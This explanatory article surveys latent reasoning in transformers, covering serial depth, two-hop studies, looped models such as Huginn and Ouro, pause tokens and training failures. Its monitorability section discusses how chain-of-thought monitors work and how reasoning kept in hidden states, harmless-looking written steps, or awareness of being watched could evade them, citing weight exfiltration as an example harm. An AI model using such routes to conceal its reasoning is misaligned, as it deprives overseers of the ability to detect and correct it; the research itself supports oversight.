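# Latent-space reasoning in transformers: repeated layers, compressed memory and diffusion-style refinement

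## How a transformer computes between one written token and the next

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that a language model carries out in its internal numbers and leaves out of its text. Most current models tackle hard problems by writing instead. They produce a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning in ordinary words, and read it back while they work towards an answer. Several newer designs move part of that work inside the network: some run the same layers repeatedly or feed internal states back in as inputs, while others carry a compressed memory along the text or refine a whole draft over many passes. Developers hope to get more reasoning out of a smaller, cheaper model. Safety researchers worry, because people can read a chain of thought and cannot read a list of several thousand numbers. Their informal name for long reasoning in that unreadable form is "neuralese", and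 worry about it spread in September 2026 after a report that OpenAI's Astra model repeats its layers, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

Almost all of these designs change how information moves through the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly every leading language model.

### One forward pass

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The capital of the country where Picasso was born is", the model looks up each token in a table, called the embedding, and gets a vector of up to several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then changes each vector step by step. Meta's Llama 3 has 32 layers in its 8-billion-parameter version and 80 in its 70-billion-parameter version.

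A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so earlier results stay available unless a later layer cancels them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes information within a single position, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, explain. For attention, the model turns the hidden state at every position into a key, which works as a label, and a value, which is the content on offer. The current position sends out a query, compares it with the keys at its own and all earlier positions, and takes in a mixture of the values, weighted by how well each key matches. Leaving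 aside some rescaling, one layer therefore does this to a hidden state *h*:

*h′* = *h* + attention(*h*, keys, values)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A sampler then picks a token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one. The computation from embedding to probabilities is one forward pass.

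The model adds the chosen token to the text and starts the next pass from it. A key-value cache holds the keys and values of every earlier position at every layer, so the model does not process the whole prompt again. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this cache as a pair of matrices per layer that grow with the length of the context.

### Fixed depth, and the way around it

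Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. To find it for a forward pass, trace where a hidden state can get its information. It draws on the layer below at its own position, and on keys and values at earlier positions, which also come from the layer below. Information moves up the stack and forward along the text, and never down. Any route from the prompt to the next-token probabilities thus climbs each layer once at most. In a 32-layer model that makes 32 layer steps, whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. A longer prompt gives the model more to do side by side at each level and adds nothing to the height. (Researchers use a finer count, opaque serial depth, for the longest chain of steps that bypasses readable text.)

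A model can get past the limit of 32 layer steps per pass by writing out intermediate results. Each token it samples from the output of layer 32 becomes an input to layer 1. If it first writes "Picasso was born in Spain," the word "Spain" is now an input, and the model can use all 32 layers to look up the capital. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens allows computation paths of up to 32,000 layer steps through the same 32 layers.

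A written token can hold far fewer bits than the hidden state it is computed from. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂ 130,000, or about 17 bits, and usually less, because ordinary text is fairly predictable. Zhu and colleagues compare a token of about 15 bits with a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits, a ratio of roughly 2,700 to one. That ratio compares storage, and the gap in usable content must be smaller because no network uses every bit pattern as a separate message, but the gap is unlikely to disappear.

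The key-value cache also survives from one pass to the next, and it holds far more than the sampled token's 17 bits. But each layer can look up only what that same layer stored at earlier positions. For example, only layer 20 can look up what layer 20 stored, and only the layers above it benefit. An ordinary transformer can feed this information back into its first layer only through a token, a limit called the text bottleneck. Zhu and colleagues describe latent reasoning as written reasoning without the decoding operation. If *S* is the stored context, a written step is Decode(Transform(*x*, *S*)), where decoding reduces the result to a token. A latent step is Transform(*z*, *S*), and the resulting vector *z* goes straight into the next step.

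### Reasoning across the layers

A model can still do some reasoning within a few dozen layers. The usual test is a two-hop question, which needs two facts in sequence. To complete the Picasso prompt without writing intermediate steps, a model must get from Picasso to Spain (the bridge entity) and then from Spain to Madrid. A correct answer alone is weak evidence of this reasoning, since Picasso and Madrid appear together in plenty of training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text.

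Changing the middle step inside the model is a more direct check. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", suppressed the internal features that represented Texas, and activated those for California. The model answered Sacramento. They also found that the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so this example doesn't establish how common the pattern is.

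In a broader test, published in July 2026 as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word and layer, it finds the direction in the residual stream that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The researchers could use these directions to read a concept the model hadn't written and to replace it with another. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents "spider" in its middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing that representation with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

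Across 50 two-hop prompts, with the replacement drawn at random from the same category, the swap made the matching new answer the top-ranked one in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the "spider" direction might already contain a little "eight", which would let the swap insert part of the answer directly, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves at various depths. Swapping the middle step took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which is consistent with the model identifying the animal before working out how many legs it has. Where swaps failed, the model may have used another route, or the lens, which covers only concepts that fit in one token, may have captured the step poorly. A cruder intervention also suggests that the model uses these directions to reason. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*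 (2026) reports that removing the most active ones altogether reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero but left the model fluent.

The researchers also gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. On a scale where 100 is the last layer, the intermediate value 21 first ranked top in the lens's output at around layer 71. 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 ranked top only in the final layers. The model had done three dependent steps in the right order and had very few layers left for a fourth.

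*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer picture of a model running out of layers. It tested six open models, each on several hundred queries drawn from a collection of 82,020 two-hop queries. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity became decodable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed despite being able to recall both facts. Four of the six models showed such a lag. The researchers then copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token position and let the pass continue. This corrected up to 66 percent of the failed questions. That figure is an upper bound, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. Even so, it suggests that in many of the failures the model had a useful intermediate result but lacked suitable layers to complete the answer.

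Whether a model can combine two facts without writing out the steps evidently depends on how it learned them, as well as on how many layers it has left after finding the first. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. The models did well when they could write out the steps and no better than chance when they could not. The order in which the layers store the facts does not seem to explain this failure. If the marriage were stored in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the model would identify Hay too late to look up her birthplace. But facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, so accuracy should have been near 50 percent, and training Llama 3 8B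 to store them in the right order did not help. Models did succeed without written steps when one of the two facts was a real one from pretraining, or when both invented facts had appeared in the same training document.

Layers do not always work hop by hop, either. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that they did so on two-hop questions. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became decodable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. Accuracy still fell on longer chains. They report that when GPT-J-6B could recall every individual fact involved, it correctly answered 44 percent of two-hop questions and 19 percent of four-hop questions. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 59 and 41 percent. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not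 Enough* (2026) describes this gap between recalling facts and combining them as persistent.

### Why long reasoning has to surface as text

The bottleneck limits capability, but about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that it helps oversight. In an ordinary transformer, information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the chain of thought, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through written tokens. The researchers add that many of the most serious harms, such as a model copying its own weights out of a company's servers unnoticed, probably require more planning than a single pass can hold. They also expect a model that learned language from human text to use words, by default, in roughly their human sense. A monitor, an automated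 system that reads the chain of thought and flags suspicious passages, would then have a chance to detect dangerous reasoning as it happens.

In a standard transformer, information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the written token. Latent reasoning can add a second path by feeding the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, and nobody can read the information that path carries. Repeating layers is a milder change that lets the model take more steps before it needs the text, so fewer tasks require it to write down intermediate results.

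The rest of the argument can fail even in an ordinary transformer. Korbak and colleagues note that training that rewards only correct answers may let the written reasoning drift away from legible English. Some harmful acts require little reasoning. A model might also write harmless-looking steps while the incriminating reasoning stays in its hidden states, because the architecture guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears as text.

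Why a model writes its steps down also matters for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. If Opus 4.5 writes "21" and "42" on the way to 49, it shows propensity, because it can do the sum without them. For a calculation with several hundred dependent steps, it would have to think out loud. A training penalty on long chains of thought could weaken the propensity, and so could the model's awareness that someone is reading. The necessity lasts until the model can do more in a single pass, through a new architecture or better use of its layers. A clean transcript is therefore weak evidence of safety on any task that the model could have done without writing its steps down.

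Researchers can try to identify which tasks require written steps by forbidding those steps and seeing where the model fails. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much monitoring has succeeded so far because models need to write out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues doubt that two-hop questions will settle this, and would rather have an agent attempt a realistic task while another model reads its chain of thought and tries to catch misbehaviour.

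## Sorting latent-reasoning methods by where the hidden state goes

Papers on latent reasoning file the same methods under different headings, and they use the word "horizontal" in at least three senses. It is safer to trace what happens to the hidden state. Four questions cover almost any design:

1. Where does the state go? It may return to earlier layers at the same token position or pass to later positions, or the model may revise a whole draft at once.
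2. Does the model pass on a vector or a token, which holds far less?
3. Who sets the number of steps? A developer can fix it in training, the model can learn when to stop, or a user can choose it at run time.
4. Does readable text interrupt the path? Text counts only if the information has to go through it. A model can print a word at every position while a hidden memory runs alongside.

In an ordinary chain of thought, each forward pass produces a readable token that is passed to the next position, and the model determines when to stop. A continuous thought replaces that token with the top layer's vector, while an abstract token is still a symbol but has no meaning people can read.

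### Three update equations

In their 2025 survey, Zhu and colleagues divide the field into vertical recurrence, horizontal recurrence and refinement by diffusion. The equations below simplify theirs and put them in one notation, where *t* is a position in the text and *r* counts rounds of computation.

Vertical recurrence runs a block of layers again on its own output:

*h*ₜ⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = *F*(*h*ₜ⁽ʳ⁾, *S*)

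Here *h* is the hidden state, *F* is the repeated block and *S* is the stored context. The position stays the same and only the round changes. A four-layer block that runs eight times performs 32 layer steps with the parameters of only four layers. In some looped models, such as Huginn, the user can change the number of rounds at run time.

Horizontal recurrence carries a memory of fixed size along the text:

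*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

At each token, the model shrinks the old memory matrix by a factor *α* between 0 and 1, then adds the product of the new token's value *v* and key *k*. Multiplying the matrix by a query returns a mixture of the values whose keys match the query. Unlike the key-value cache, this matrix stays the same size and blends its contents. As of 2025, Zhu and colleagues had found no evidence that such memories improve reasoning. They include these memories among latent-reasoning methods because updating a memory thousands of times along a text resembles passing a state through many layers.

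Diffusion revises a whole draft:

*x*ₜ⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = *F*ₜ(*x*₁⁽ʳ⁾, …, *x*ₙ⁽ʳ⁾) if *m*ₜ⁽ʳ⁾ = 1, and *x*ₜ⁽ʳ⁾ otherwise

In masked diffusion, *x*ₜ is the token or blank at position *t*, and *m* marks the positions that the model may change in a given round. Each position can draw on all the others, so the end of a draft can influence its beginning. Another version works on vectors instead of tokens; it starts from random noise and denoises every position in every round.

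### Where continuous thoughts belong

Coconut, the best-known continuous-thought method, feeds the top-layer hidden state at one position into the first layer at the next position. CODI, a later method, does the same but first passes the state through a small extra network.

Zhu and colleagues call this vertical because the model runs the same layers over its own output, though they also describe it as a bridge to horizontal memory. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) accept that grouping but divide it into depth-based and width-based methods. Depth-based methods repeat layers without adding positions, while width-based methods, including Coconut and CODI, add a position for each thought, which later positions can attend to.

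*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) sorts latent-reasoning methods into three families. Vertical methods reason inside the hidden states of existing positions, horizontal methods such as Coconut and CODI produce extra vectors one at a time, and parallel methods refine a block of vectors together. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mainly distinguishes strategies that add tokens from mechanisms internal to the network. Under this division, continuous thoughts belong with pause tokens, while repeated layers count as internal mechanisms.

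The two groupings differ over which property of continuous thoughts matters. Continuous thoughts resemble loops in the number of sequential steps they allow. A 32-layer model that feeds back six of them can take up to 7 × 32 = 224 layer steps before its first answer token. They resemble tokens in their use of memory, since each one leaves keys and values at every layer for later positions to look up. Someone auditing hidden reasoning therefore needs Zhu and colleagues' grouping, while Dilgren and Wiegreffe's is more useful to an engineer budgeting memory. The term "horizontal" needs a definition because its meaning varies between papers. Zhu and colleagues use it for compressed memory, Ouali and colleagues use it for continuous thoughts, and *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) uses it for written steps.

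PCCoT, a variant of Coconut, shows that these labels are not applied consistently. It recomputes a block of continuous thoughts together for a few rounds. Zhu and colleagues list it beside Coconut as vertical. Ouali and colleagues list it as parallel but introduce it as a form of looping in their review of earlier work. Both descriptions fit, because the model feeds the states back to the first layer and revises a whole block of positions at once. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) deliberately combines the two, repeating a block of layers to refine a fixed set of latent positions jointly.

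Ouali and colleagues class the number of steps as adjustable for looped models and as fixed during training for Coconut, CODI and PCCoT. Users can still feed back more thoughts at run time, but accuracy peaks at six thoughts for CODI and three rounds for PCCoT.

### Pause and filler tokens

A pause token is a dummy input that delays the answer. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) appended 10 or 50 copies of a learned pause token to each question and ignored the model's output until the last copy. With *K* tokens in the question and *M* pauses, every layer computes *K* + *M* vectors instead of *K* before the answer begins.

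Pauses helped more when they were used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A model with 1 billion parameters trained this way beat the standard version on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, but its accuracy on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K rose only from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. With pauses only in fine-tuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and accuracy on GSM8K fell.

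Pauses and other filler let the model do more work in parallel, as a longer prompt would. The input at a pause position is the same token whatever the model has computed so far, so information still passes up through each layer only once, and the vertical label doesn't fit. Ouali and colleagues make this point in their text, although their table lists pause tokens as vertical. Zhu and colleagues also classify them as vertical, describing pauses and other filler as additional recurrent iterations.

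*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) supports the same reading with a proof about transformers that have a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Without pauses, these transformers can compute only part of AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with and, or and not gates. With enough pauses, they can compute all of it. At somewhat higher precision, pauses let them compute TC⁰, which adds majority-vote gates. Circuits in both classes have fixed depth, so the pauses add width to the computation.

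Some recent large models can use meaningless filler to improve their answers without being trained to do so. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent on small systems of equations, but only from 21 to 24 percent on sums of two recalled facts. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model could not yet see the question at those positions.

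The researchers then examined the model with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see which words that state favours. With 25 dots, the intermediate values formed over more positions but in the same order of layers as without filler, which suggests that the model was still doing the computation of a single pass. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

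The filler positions also affect the answer. When Brauer and colleagues copied the keys and values at these positions from one system of equations into another, the first system's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15 among the candidate tokens. The model gave that answer outright in only 6.4 percent of cases, so the filler carried only part of the computation. In tasks with clear intermediate values like these, an automated pipeline recovered the values from the hidden states 82 to 94 percent of the time, even though the visible filler was only dots.

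Pause tokens and latent feedback can also lead models to solve problems in different ways. On graph-search problems, *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) finds that latent-reasoning models represent variables of the search, but it finds no comparable sign in a pause-token model. The pause-token model's accuracy depended heavily on a local clue, the number of links pointing to each candidate answer.

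### Mixtures and invented tokens

A model can also pass on a weighted mixture of token embeddings. Instead of choosing one word, it multiplies each word's embedding *E*(*w*) by that word's probability *p*(*w*) and adds up the results:

*e* = Σ *p*(*w*) *E*(*w*)

The Pondering LM, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, feeds this mixture, *e*, back several times to refine the hidden state before predicting each token. The path is vertical, and *e* is a vector. If nearly all the probability falls on one word, *e* is close to that word's embedding and carries little more information than a token would. When the probability is spread out, the exact proportions can carry much more. Logging them produces a list of candidate words, which may not reveal what the layers do with the mixture. A design that sent *e* to the next position instead would be a form of continuous thought limited to mixtures of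 word embeddings.

Abstract tokens take the same route as a written chain of thought and keep its bottleneck, but no reader can follow them without decoding. Zhu and colleagues describe training a compressor, a VQ-VAE, to replace the early part of a written solution with symbols from a learned codebook, while the later steps stay in words. A hypothetical codebook of 1,024 symbols would allow 10 bits per symbol, fewer than an ordinary token can carry.

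Zhu and colleagues classify this method as vertical, while Chen and colleagues put it among discrete tokens, next to pauses. Neither heading reflects what is useful for oversight, which is that the symbols are at least discrete, so a monitor can log them exactly and try to learn what each one stands for. Chen and colleagues' discrete-token category also includes markers that introduce a "memory" or a "reason" step, which hide little if the step that follows is in plain words.

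### Reasoning moved into the weights

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, train a model to write out its reasoning, then gradually delete the written steps as training continues. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. (It writes each number's digits in reverse, so the working reads "8 4 + 0 6 3".) Training then drops the 8, then the 4, and so on. After six deletions, the model writes the answer immediately after the question.

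If *x* is the question, *y* the answer, *z*₁ to *z*ₘ the reasoning tokens and *s* the number deleted so far, the model minimises

−log *P*(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*)

Each deletion changes this objective abruptly, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser's running statistics after each deletion, and sometimes removed more tokens than scheduled to make the transition to the next stage less abrupt.

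GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99 percent accuracy without writing out its steps, and it answered about 11 times faster than the version that wrote them out. When trained on answers alone, the same model reached 29 percent with four-digit numbers and 0 percent with nine-digit numbers. Word problems were harder to internalise. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B reached 51 percent, compared with 38 percent when trained on answers alone and 68 percent with written reasoning. Phi-3 3.8B barely benefited, reaching 31 percent, compared with 28 percent from answers alone and 74 percent with written reasoning.

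The finished model runs ordinary forward passes, though Ouali and colleagues call the method vertical and Chen and colleagues list it under internal mechanisms. Training changed only the weights, so no state returns to an earlier layer and the serial depth is the same as before. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so it cannot be replaying a 246-token written solution one step at a time. Many of the digit products in a long multiplication are independent, and the layers presumably learned to compute them in parallel. A long transcript therefore doesn't prove that a task needs long sequential reasoning. With eleven-digit numbers, the same model could not absorb all the steps, but it kept accuracy above 70 percent at four times the speed when it still wrote some of them.

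### The families compared

In the table, *L* is the number of layers in the whole model and *B* is the number in a repeated block. The table includes written reasoning for comparison.

| Family | What the model carries forward | Along which axis | How serial depth grows | What a person can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | A word token | Top layer to first layer, next position | Up to *L* steps per token | The text |
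| Repeated layers | A vector | Back to earlier layers, same position | *B* steps per extra loop | Nothing until the next token |
| Continuous thoughts | A vector | Top layer to first layer, next position | Up to *L* steps per thought | Nothing until the answer, or a text step, begins |
| Token mixtures | A weighted sum of word embeddings | Back to the first layer, same or next position | Up to *L* steps per cycle | Candidate words and their weights, if logged |
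| Abstract tokens | A symbol from a learned codebook | Top layer to first layer, next position | Up to *L* steps per symbol | Symbols without an ordinary meaning |
| Compressed memory | A matrix or vector of fixed size | Along the text, within a layer | One update per token, though linear updates can run in parallel | The output text, which the memory bypasses |
| Diffusion | A whole draft, in tokens or vectors | All positions at once | Up to *L* steps per round | Unfinished drafts if in tokens; noisy vectors otherwise |
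| Pause and filler tokens | Extra keys and values | Later positions, upwards only | No growth | Dots or other filler |
| Internalised chain of thought | Nothing beyond an ordinary pass | None added | No growth | The answer alone |

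## Building and training a transformer that repeats its layers

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the transformer's stack of separate layers with a single block that runs several times. Each run updates all positions in parallel. Before each run, the model adds a signal encoding the position and run number to the hidden states, so the block can distinguish between runs.

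The model can also stop after a different number of steps at each position. After every step it predicts a halting probability for each position. Once a position halts, the model copies its state forward unchanged until the other positions halt or reach a maximum number of steps. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, positions ran for an average of 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three. But most of the benefit came from repeating the block. With 10,000 training examples per task, a standard transformer averaged 15.2 percent error, the repeated block 0.23 percent and the version with halting 0.21 percent. On machine translation, halting made the results slightly worse.

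Learned halting was also awkward to train. In the original mechanism, the penalty for extra computation sends a gradient only through the last step, which biases the training signal. PonderNet, a method from 2021, removed this bias by treating the stopping point as a probability distribution over steps. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) describes a broader trend towards dropping learned halting. Of two later, larger open models, Huginn was trained with loop counts drawn at random, while Ouro learns an exit rule.

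### Huginn: a loop between ordinary layers

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens. It repeats only its middle layers, because earlier research on ordinary transformers had found that the first and last layers differ noticeably from the rest, while the middle ones are largely interchangeable. Huginn has two opening layers, a core of four layers that loops, and two closing layers. If *x* is the input text and *R* the loop count, the model computes

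*e* = Open(*x*)

*h*⁽⁰⁾ = random noise

*h*⁽ʳ⁾ = Core(*h*⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾, *e*), for *r* = 1, …, *R*

next-token probabilities = Close(*h*⁽ᴿ⁾)

The core receives *e* again at every loop. A learned matrix reduces the concatenated current state and *e* from 10,560 numbers to 5,280 before the four layers run. Geiping and colleagues compare this with gradient descent, which has to use the data at every step. Adding the two vectors worked equally well in small models, but the matrix worked better at full size.

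The random starting state encourages the model to learn a computation that converges to the same result from any starting point, a property called path independence. Geiping and colleagues also tried giving the core the current loop number, as the Universal Transformer does, but this interfered with path independence, and the resulting models could not extrapolate.

A pass with *R* loops goes through 2 + 4*R* + 2 layers, so the eight stored layers give 20 effective layers with 4 loops, 132 with 32 and 260 with 64.

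During training, Huginn's loop count came from a two-step draw:

log *λ* ~ Normal(log 32 − 1/8, 1/2)

*R* = 1 + Poisson(*λ*)

The first line draws a rate *λ* that averages 32, with a standard deviation of 1/2 on the logarithmic scale. The second draws a whole number around that rate and adds one. The average loop count is therefore 33, although Geiping and colleagues usually give it as 32. The distribution has a long upper tail, with a median of about 29 and roughly one draw in twenty above 64. In the full-size run, all the processors used the same draw for each small batch, because those with few loops would otherwise have been idle until the others finished.

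Training adjusts the weights by working backwards from the error through the steps that produced it, which requires keeping the intermediate results of those steps in memory. Huginn's training went back through only the last eight loops, so the memory needed did not grow with the loop count. The opening layers were still adjusted in every update because *e* enters each of those eight loops. Earlier loops were not corrected directly and improved only because they use the same weights as the later ones. Even with this shortcut, pretraining took nearly as much computation as pretraining an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters.

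### Ouro: looping the whole stack, with an exit gate

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeat the entire stack of layers. Their Ouro family includes a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and one with 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Four loops give them 96 and 192 effective layers. Pretraining used 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn's did. Ouro makes a full next-token prediction after every loop, so training can measure the loss at each depth, whereas Huginn's training measures it only after the last loop.

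After loop *t*, an exit gate reads the top hidden state and outputs *g*ₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop *t* is

*p*ₜ = *g*ₜ (1 − *g*₁)(1 − *g*₂) … (1 − *g*ₜ₋₁)

and the final loop takes whatever probability is left. For example, gate values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops give stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. At run time, the user sets a threshold, and the model stops at the first loop where the running total reaches it. The totals here are 0.2, 0.6, 0.84 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after two loops and a threshold of 0.9 makes it run all four.

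Pretraining adjusts the gate and the language model together. For each token, it minimises

Σ *p*ₜ *ℓ*ₜ − *β* *H*(*p*)

where *ℓ*ₜ is the loss of the prediction after loop *t*, and *H* is entropy, which is highest when the stopping probabilities are equal. Without the entropy term, the gate tends to collapse onto the last loop. Deeper loops usually predict a little better, so the gate gives them more probability. They then receive more of the training signal, improve further and attract still more probability. The coefficient *β* was 0.1 at first and 0.05 later.

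In a second stage, Zhu, Wang and colleagues freeze the language model and train the gate on whether each loop helped. If *I* is the amount by which the latest loop lowered the loss, or zero if it did not, the target probability of continuing is

*w* = σ(50 (*I* − 0.005))

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99. They describe the target as near 0 when the model should stop, but *I* cannot be negative, so with these constants *w* never falls below 0.44. A useless loop therefore teaches the gate to be only slightly more likely to stop than to continue, which leaves much of the decision to the user's threshold. The rule also looks at one loop at a time, so it can't credit a loop that prepares an improvement in the next one.

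### Stopping early and storing keys and values

Huginn can stop early without a gate. Geiping and colleagues compare the predictions after two successive loops and stop when the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, falls below 0.0005. With this rule, the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, fell slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56. The model needed 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, so the rule evidently measures how quickly a prediction settles rather than how difficult people would find the question.

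When tokens stop after different numbers of loops, the key-value cache has gaps. If one token stops after 8 loops and the next runs for 20, the first token has no keys and values for loops 9 to 20. For those loops, Huginn uses the first token's keys and values from loop 8, the deepest available. This works because the same matrices produce the keys and values in every loop, so entries from different loops are compatible.

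The cache also gets much larger, since each loop stores its own keys and values. If every attention head in Huginn stores them at 16 bits, a single token takes about 2.8 megabytes at 32 loops. A context of 4,096 tokens takes 11.4 gigabytes, more than the 7 gigabytes the model's weights take at the same precision. The larger cache can therefore use more memory than looping saves on parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that this overhead can make looped models impractical on devices with little memory. It also notes that loops run one after another, so each one further delays the next token.

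Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could reuse a fixed number of cache slots, with later loops overwriting earlier ones. With four slots, the cache for the same 4,096-token context would take about 1.7 gigabytes. The MT-Bench score was 5.86, higher than with the full cache, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. MT-Bench tests conversation, so it may also miss damage to long chains of reasoning.

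Another shortcut starts the loops for each token from the previous token's final state instead of random noise. This saves one or two loops per token, but it also passes the hidden state to the next position, much as a continuous thought does, so computation that never appears in the text can continue from token to token. An engineer could turn this on at run time without retraining the model.

### Converting an existing model

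A developer can convert an ordinary pretrained model into a looped one instead of pretraining from scratch. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, do this by gradually increasing the loop count during further training. This preserves performance and reduces total computation, as the early updates run through fewer layers. For a given amount of computation, the converted models did better on mathematics than the original models did with ordinary further training.

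*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes more of the method. The conversion divides the model into opening, core and closing layers, as in Huginn, and draws loop counts from the same kind of distribution. The training loss combines the prediction loss, measured only after the last loop, with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The converted model has no exit gate. The released conversions include Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 models with about 1 billion parameters each.

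The difficult part is connecting the end of the core back to its beginning. In the original model, the core's first layer was trained on the output of the opening layers. On the second loop, it instead receives the output of the core's last layer, which may have a different scale and arrangement. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) treats this mismatch as a central concern, along with preserving the original model's behaviour. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) handles the connection with a small adapter that merges the core's latest output with that of the opening layers. Its method first removes some of the original layers, then trains the looped model to recover the lost performance.

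If an ordinary model's weights are public, someone other than its developer can convert it into a looped one. This matters for tracking which models reason in hidden states.

### How training fails

Huginn's first two full-size runs failed for different reasons. In the first, each loop mixed information between tokens until every token had almost the same hidden state, and learning stalled. Geiping and colleagues changed the normalisation, which rescales hidden states to a standard size, and used the learned matrix instead of simple addition to combine the input with the hidden state. The second run recovered from a similar start, but its predictions were just as good with 1 loop as with 32 because the model had learned to ignore the state from the previous loop. This failure is easy to miss because the training loss still falls, but comparing the loss at several loop counts early in a run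 can reveal it.

The third run succeeded with a lower learning rate and normalisation before and after each part of a layer. Geiping and colleagues give the peak rate as 4 × 10⁻⁵ in their account of these runs but 5 × 10⁻⁴ in their list of settings, so anyone reproducing the run should check the released code.

Hidden states can also grow out of control. In *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same six-layer stack with 6, 9 and 12 loops. Within 2,000 training steps, the 12-loop model was stuck at a high loss while its hidden states kept growing. The 9-loop model continued to learn, but its loss was higher than the 6-loop model's for most of that period. In a larger version with 12 layers and 318 million parameters, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 41.7 percent with three loops to 37.3 percent with six and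 24.9 percent with nine. The nine-loop model could barely predict text.

Their remedy gives every layer the previous loop's output, but only as the query for attention. The keys and values come from the current layer's input, so an oversized state from the previous loop can change how the values are mixed but doesn't add its own size to the result. This needs no extra parameters. The redesigned model trained stably with up to 12 loops and reached 43.4 percent accuracy with nine.

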